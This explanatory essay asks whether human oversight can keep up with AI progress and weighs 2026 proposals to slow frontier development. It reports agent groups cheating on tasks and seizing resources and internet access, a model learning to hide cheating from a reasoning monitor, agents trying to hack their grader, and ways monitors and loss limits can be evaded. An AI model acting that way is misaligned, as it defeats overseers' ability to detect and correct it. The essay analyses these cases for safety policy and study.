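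Some researchers think this makes AI easier to treat as a human tool. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Henry Farrell and colleagues, groups AI models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what others know. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that intelligence is social, so developers should aim to improve human cooperation instead of building machines to replace people. But unlike a library, an AI agent acts on the information it contains.

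AI systems can also pass on skills with less loss than people can. In Henrich's model, 30,000 human learners improve a skill of difficulty 8 by about 2.9β per generation, where β is the spread of their results. If 30,000 AI systems copied the skill exactly, they would gain about 10.9β, as long as they still tried different approaches. They also wouldn't have to wait a human generation for each gain. This is only an analogy, because developers still have to identify the best attempt and train the model on it.

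AI agents have already begun, without permission, to share what they learn. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that groups of agents at OpenAI cooperated over the summer to cheat on tasks and obtain resources and internet access. The agents debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called these groups "civilizations". They were short-lived, but they developed within months, whereas human culture accumulated over thousands of generations.

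The best reply is that people can learn from machines. Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, used an experiment and a simulation to study when strategies found by machines spread among people. People kept a strategy and passed it on if it was hard to find alone, they could learn it, and they could see that it worked. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that the players made better decisions and tried more new moves after AI surpassed them. Yet the best programs still beat them easily. Supervisors don't have to match the system they supervise, but some discoveries may be too hard for them to learn.

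### Could supervision grow fast enough?

AI is developing faster than human culture did. One reply is that new tools for learning and communication sped up cultural growth, and AI may do the same. Another, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that AI cannot change society faster than people adopt it. In a talk at the World Bank's *ABCDE 2025* conference, Narayanan said that the speed at which people adapt is "not really changing very much".

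This observation can also count against the optimistic argument, because supervisors themselves have to adapt. The observation is reassuring where AI has to wait for supervisors, as when a hospital tests a diagnostic tool before buying it. But AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without going through their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures probably differ so much because the surveys asked different doctors different questions.

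Inside AI companies, the evidence favors the AI Futures Project's view. Little prevents these companies from using their latest models immediately, and their agents' output has been doubling every one to three months. The progress in mathematics since Narayanan's talk also contradicts his claim there that the unusual period of rapid AI innovation had already ended.

Human attention poses a separate problem because it does not grow. The best reply is that it was just as limited while human power grew, and people gained that power by relying on things they did not check. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the example of coffee, which reaches customers through the work of countless farmers, scientists, drivers and baristas whom no customer supervises.

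How much this helps depends on how far AI tools can replace human attention in oversight. Suppose

oversight capacity = attention^a × AI tools^(1 − a),

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of human attention. Attention stays constant, while the quality of the tools and the amount of work needing oversight both double every six months.

| Weight of human attention (a) | Share of work covered after 2 years | After 5 years |
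|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Coverage keeps falling unless attention has no weight. In that case, coverage stays complete, but AI does all the overseeing and people no longer understand or control anything. People could keep up if the need for oversight grew more slowly than the tools improved. With a weight of 0.25, the need would have to double every eight months instead of every six. More reliable AI or rules that each cover many actions might slow its growth that much.

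Better tools would help more if they arrived before the problems they address. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people should deliberately speed up certain uses of AI, such as assistants that help decision-makers understand a fast-changing situation and tools that automate negotiation between AI companies or countries. Even a few months may matter when AI is improving quickly, and developers could make these tools available sooner by collecting the right training data or building products around existing models.

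This is a sensible response to the third premise, because AI companies may otherwise improve the tools that sell best and neglect the ones supervisors need. But people still have to learn how to use the tools and when to trust them. Coordination tools would also help companies work together against a regulator.

### What if the AI adapts to its supervisors?

Unlike a river being measured, an AI system may change its behavior to pass an inspection. But inspection can also select for plants that pass it, even though plants have no intent to deceive. Rye began as a weed in wheat fields, and because farmers pulled out the rye they could recognize, the surviving plants looked more and more like wheat.

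Training can have the same effect on AI. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they penalized the monitored model for reasoning the monitor flagged, it learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. An AI system may adapt more quickly than rye did, because it can also read about its supervisors' methods and plan around them.

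People have long supervised other people, who also adapt. The record is mixed, as the banks' risk models showed. But supervisors of AI have some advantages that no employer has had. They can freeze a model, copy it and put it in the same situation 1,000 times with small changes. They can also keep some checks out of training, so training cannot select for models that pass them. These methods work less well if the model recognizes a test, which current models sometimes do.

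*AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026) compares AI to crops and livestock, which people shaped without designing every part. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was, so people can get useful results from something they don't fully understand. But farmers had that long to make mistakes, and a bad harvest or a difficult horse affected only the people nearby.

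### What if the supervisors' tools are AI too?

A telescope may distort an image, but it can't deliberately hide a particular star. AI tools can have the same blind spots as the systems they check, and might share their aims. If supervisors need a second AI to check the first, they also seem to need a third to check the second, and so on.

People solved a similar problem when they learned to make tools more accurate than the ones they started with. One method, which the engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted in the nineteenth century, produces flat metal plates without a flat one to copy. A worker scrapes two plates until they fit together, but one may bulge where the other is hollow, so the worker adds a third plate and compares all three in pairs. If the first plate bulges, the second must be hollow to fit it, and the third must bulge to fit the second, so the first and third don't fit each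 other. All three pairs fit only if every plate is flat.

The method works because every error shows up in at least one of the three comparisons. Nobody has found an arrangement of AI checkers that guarantees this, and checkers with the same blind spot would agree with each other and miss the error.

Still, AI tools can sometimes give people power over a system stronger than they are. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It found that KataGo often failed to detect when an opponent was encircling a large group of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. This is the best small-scale evidence for the optimistic argument, because an AI tool found a flaw that people had missed and a person then understood it well enough to use it. However, the tool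 had trained against a fixed copy of KataGo that could not adapt.

### What if institutions no longer need people?

The coffee supply chain serves customers without their supervision because the people in it want to earn money, and customers have money mainly because somebody pays for their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have likewise served people reasonably well because they depend on human labor and thought. This dependence gives people influence beyond what they exert deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

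If AI does most of the work, people's influence over institutions weakens, even without any AI system trying to seize power. A state that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose business to those that don't. Employers and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since rich companies can influence politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

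Oil-producing countries offer a rough test of whether institutions keep serving people they depend on less, because their governments can live on oil revenue and rely less on taxes. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can keep serving people after becoming less dependent on their taxes, at least if they are strong beforehand. The test is rough because even oil states need human soldiers, officials and engineers.

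*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks more reasonable after the events of 2026 than it did when Kulveit and colleagues wrote.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to work in the other direction, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo had a strong safety reputation and did well, while Uber had a poor one and sold its self-driving unit. Both predictions could be right. Customers and regulators notice car crashes, so companies can lose business over them. They are much less likely to notice that a company's managers no longer understand how it makes decisions.

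### Could a Stone Age village supervise a mining company?

Suppose a modern company opens a copper mine upstream of a farming village from 10,000 years ago. The village has 500 people and is well organized, but it has no writing, metal tools or chemistry. The villagers can order the company to stop, and a modern government enforces their orders. They can also hire some of the company's staff as advisers.

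Even without advisers, the villagers can supervise part of what matters to them. They could keep fish in a pen below the mine and halt mining whenever the fish die. They would not need to know any chemistry, and the test would still work if the company changed its methods. But it would not reveal a small amount of arsenic that causes cancer decades later, or a weakness in the dam that holds back the mine's waste.

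A chemist from the company could tell the villagers about the arsenic. If an engineer denied it, the villagers could not follow the argument, but they would know a lot about judging people. They could question the two separately, ask what each stands to gain, and refuse to let work start until the company had shown that the work was safe. They might also ask the advisers for visible evidence. A chemist could use a test strip that changes color in water containing arsenic, and the villagers could first try it on water they had added arsenic to themselves. They would then know that the strip works, but not how much arsenic is dangerous.

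The villagers would still miss any danger that no adviser mentioned. They would not know to ask about groundwater, for example. Advisers who expected to return to the company might stay silent, so the village would do better to hire people permanently and have them live there, where drinking from the river would give them a good reason to mention the arsenic. The water would not harm an AI adviser, and the villagers could not use their long experience of other people to judge its motives.

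The village also depends on the government to enforce its orders. If the mine needed local workers, the villagers could shut it down themselves by refusing to work. They would lose that power if machines ran the mine, which is the kind of loss Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The thought experiment supports the optimistic argument in one respect. The villagers had essentially modern brains and lacked knowledge rather than ability, so their young children could go to school and audit the mine in about 20 years. But if the mine replaced all its methods every six months, the methods would change 40 times before the children graduated, and much of what they had learned would be out of date. The company could help by changing its methods more slowly, or by designing each new process so that failures would still show up in the fish pen.

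## Could AI be slowed or restricted until oversight catches up?

AI developers can narrow the oversight gap by making their work easier to supervise, so that less oversight is needed. Companies and governments can restrict what agents do without approval, make mistakes easier to undo and survive, or slow the development of more capable systems.

### Restricting what agents may do

An agent that works on a copy of a customer database cannot delete the original, so nobody has to watch for that mistake. But if an agent needs approval to act, every request takes up someone's time. If 30,000 agents each ask for approval ten times a day and each request takes three minutes, answering them takes the full working day of almost 1,900 people. If the company rules out the actions behind nine of those ten requests, fewer than 190 people can handle the rest. The agents then get less done, so a company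 may loosen its limits when a competitor does.

A limit also has to hold against an agent that looks for a way around it. Anthropic CEO Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them. A written instruction is weak protection against agents like these. Cutting off their network access is stronger, as long as they can't find a security hole.

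### Making mistakes less costly

For many errors, the damage depends on how long they last:

damage = damage per hour × hours until somebody undoes the error.

A company can reduce the first factor by sending a software update to only 1% of its users on the first day. If a fault shows up that day, the other 99% never receive it. Backups reduce the second factor. But somebody still has to notice the error, and nobody can take back leaked medical records or a stolen copy of an AI model.

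Resilience helps with errors that people cannot prevent or reverse. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models found many of them. Each fix removes a way in for a misbehaving agent or a human attacker, even when nobody is watching.

Defenders need time for such repairs. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries that they may still be dealing with the effects of one powerful model when a freely available equivalent comes out. He argues that even people who oppose strict safety rules could support slower development, because it gives society time to adapt and makes a drastic government crackdown less likely.

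### The pacing proposals of 2026

In late July, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, citing the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

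He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that researchers can study models that deceive and cheat, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Governments could block the training or use of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

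Anthropic voluntarily adopted weaker versions of some of these measures. It delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, though staff may use it for safety and security work during that time. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. This pause reduces the need for oversight outside Anthropic but not inside, where employees can still use the models.

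### How much time would these measures buy?

Using a model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Research continues during the delay, so the January run can use what researchers learn. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

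The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic kept applying it to new models. A larger slowdown would come from capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable, as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
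| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

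These figures are highly uncertain and come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. Still, the explanation for why a six-week delay has little effect is convincing. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead without giving the world much more time.

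### Limits based on pretraining loss

To slow AI down to a chosen speed, companies need a way to measure its progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model reads huge amounts of text and learns to predict each next piece. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before:

loss = average of −ln(p),

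where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability because good prediction often takes understanding. To predict the next line of a program, for example, it helps to know what the program does.

The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that produced major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after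 that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Pachocki suggests that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Unlike a fixed delay, this would make the speed of AI development depend directly on oversight.

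*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response in December, published the company's loss curve and described three drawbacks of using loss. First, loss misses what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards them for doing tasks well. Four OpenAI models show how much it can miss. Second, companies can change a model's loss by altering how they train the model or format the test. Third, a limit on loss could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

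| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 downloadable models to estimate how much a limit on loss could slow progress. Capability rose 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. A limit might therefore cut the speed of progress by about half at most, to 52% of the overall rate (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The effect could be smaller, because companies facing a limit would put more effort into other kinds of training.

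Even so, halving the speed could matter a lot. In the first section's illustration, the work doubled every six months and review capacity doubled every year. If slower progress in capability meant that the work also doubled only every year, reviewers would keep up. That is a big assumption, since companies can keep starting more agents without better models.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could evade a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks. Companies could also save up better training methods during the slowdown and advance rapidly once the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, preferably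 with limits on developing new methods.

### Could anyone verify a slowdown?

A company will be reluctant to slow down if it suspects its competitors are cheating. A verified slowdown among several companies therefore needs at least a shared definition of what they must limit, inspectors with access to confidential records, and consequences for breaking the agreement. It also has to include every company close to the frontier.

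Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its AI chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Sorting is difficult because the same chips can serve customers, test safety or train a stronger model, and some work, such as making a model follow instructions, can make it both safer and more capable. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because companies will relabel whatever capabilities work they can.

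Random checks can catch relabeling if it is common. If a company mislabels one job in 100, a random sample of 300 jobs has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabeled job. The auditor still has to recognize it, and no sample can include a job that the company left out of the log. Auditors could look for missing jobs by comparing the chip-hours in the log with the total available. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours to account for each day, including idle time. But this would not reveal chips that the company had secretly rented elsewhere, or a new training method that someone worked out on paper.

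Outsiders cannot easily verify even Anthropic's current delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Embedded evaluators could check this. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. That precedent is mixed, because German banks underreported risk in models that supervisors had approved.

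### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to slowing AI is that less careful developers will take the lead. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the more important American advantage is computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's. Lifland and colleagues add that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they learn from American models and may steal American methods.

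These replies make a slowdown of some months look feasible, provided export controls keep working. They are less convincing for a slowdown lasting the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires, which is why he wants an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the opposite criticism of Anthropic, arguing that it is racing toward superintelligence with inadequate safety standards. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

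Slowing AI could also delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, postponing AI by a year could lead to many deaths.

Companies might be able to reduce the risk of catastrophe without delaying new capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company moves computing power from customers to safety research early on and leaves capabilities research alone. Customers lose some services, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. These results depend on more computing power reliably producing useful safety knowledge,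 which is least certain for work that needs human judgment.

Critics also worry that drastic measures would concentrate power. A government that can stop a training run could favor friendly companies or punish its critics. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) warns that regulators could show favoritism if they have to judge complicated safety arguments without clear standards. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

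The design of a slowdown affects who benefits from it. A pause on releases leaves the strongest models available only to the companies that built them. A cap on capabilities research can instead widen access, because it frees computing power for customers. A licensing rule that only the largest companies could afford to meet would protect them from new competitors.

### What should a milestone measure?

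*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three things that safe development needs: progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back. A slowdown provides only the third. The milestone in Pachocki's proposal has to show whether people have used the extra time to improve the other two.

Outsiders could test a company's oversight by planting harmful actions among an agent's normal work, then measuring how many the company's monitors catch and how quickly someone stops the agent. This would be a better milestone than hiring more reviewers or writing a longer safety report, neither of which shows that anyone catches more problems. If the monitors caught all of 300 planted actions, the company could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of actions of that kind. The test should also count false alarms, because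 otherwise a monitor that flags everything would pass. The company would have to repeat the test for each new model, since a more capable one may be better at hiding harmful actions. Kaplan wants companies to track models' ability to evade monitoring, their overall capability, and how much they speed up AI research.

Anthropic has made some use of its extra time. According to Parekh, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It also restricted access to the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models. These steps add to oversight capacity, and the security fixes reduce the damage an error can do, but they do not yet show that people catch a larger share of agents' mistakes.

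Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. That leaves the decision to the company, which loses money by waiting. Its existing agents also keep working during the delay. If their output doubles every three months, it grows by about 38% in six weeks, so reviewers would have to become 38% more productive to cover the same share.
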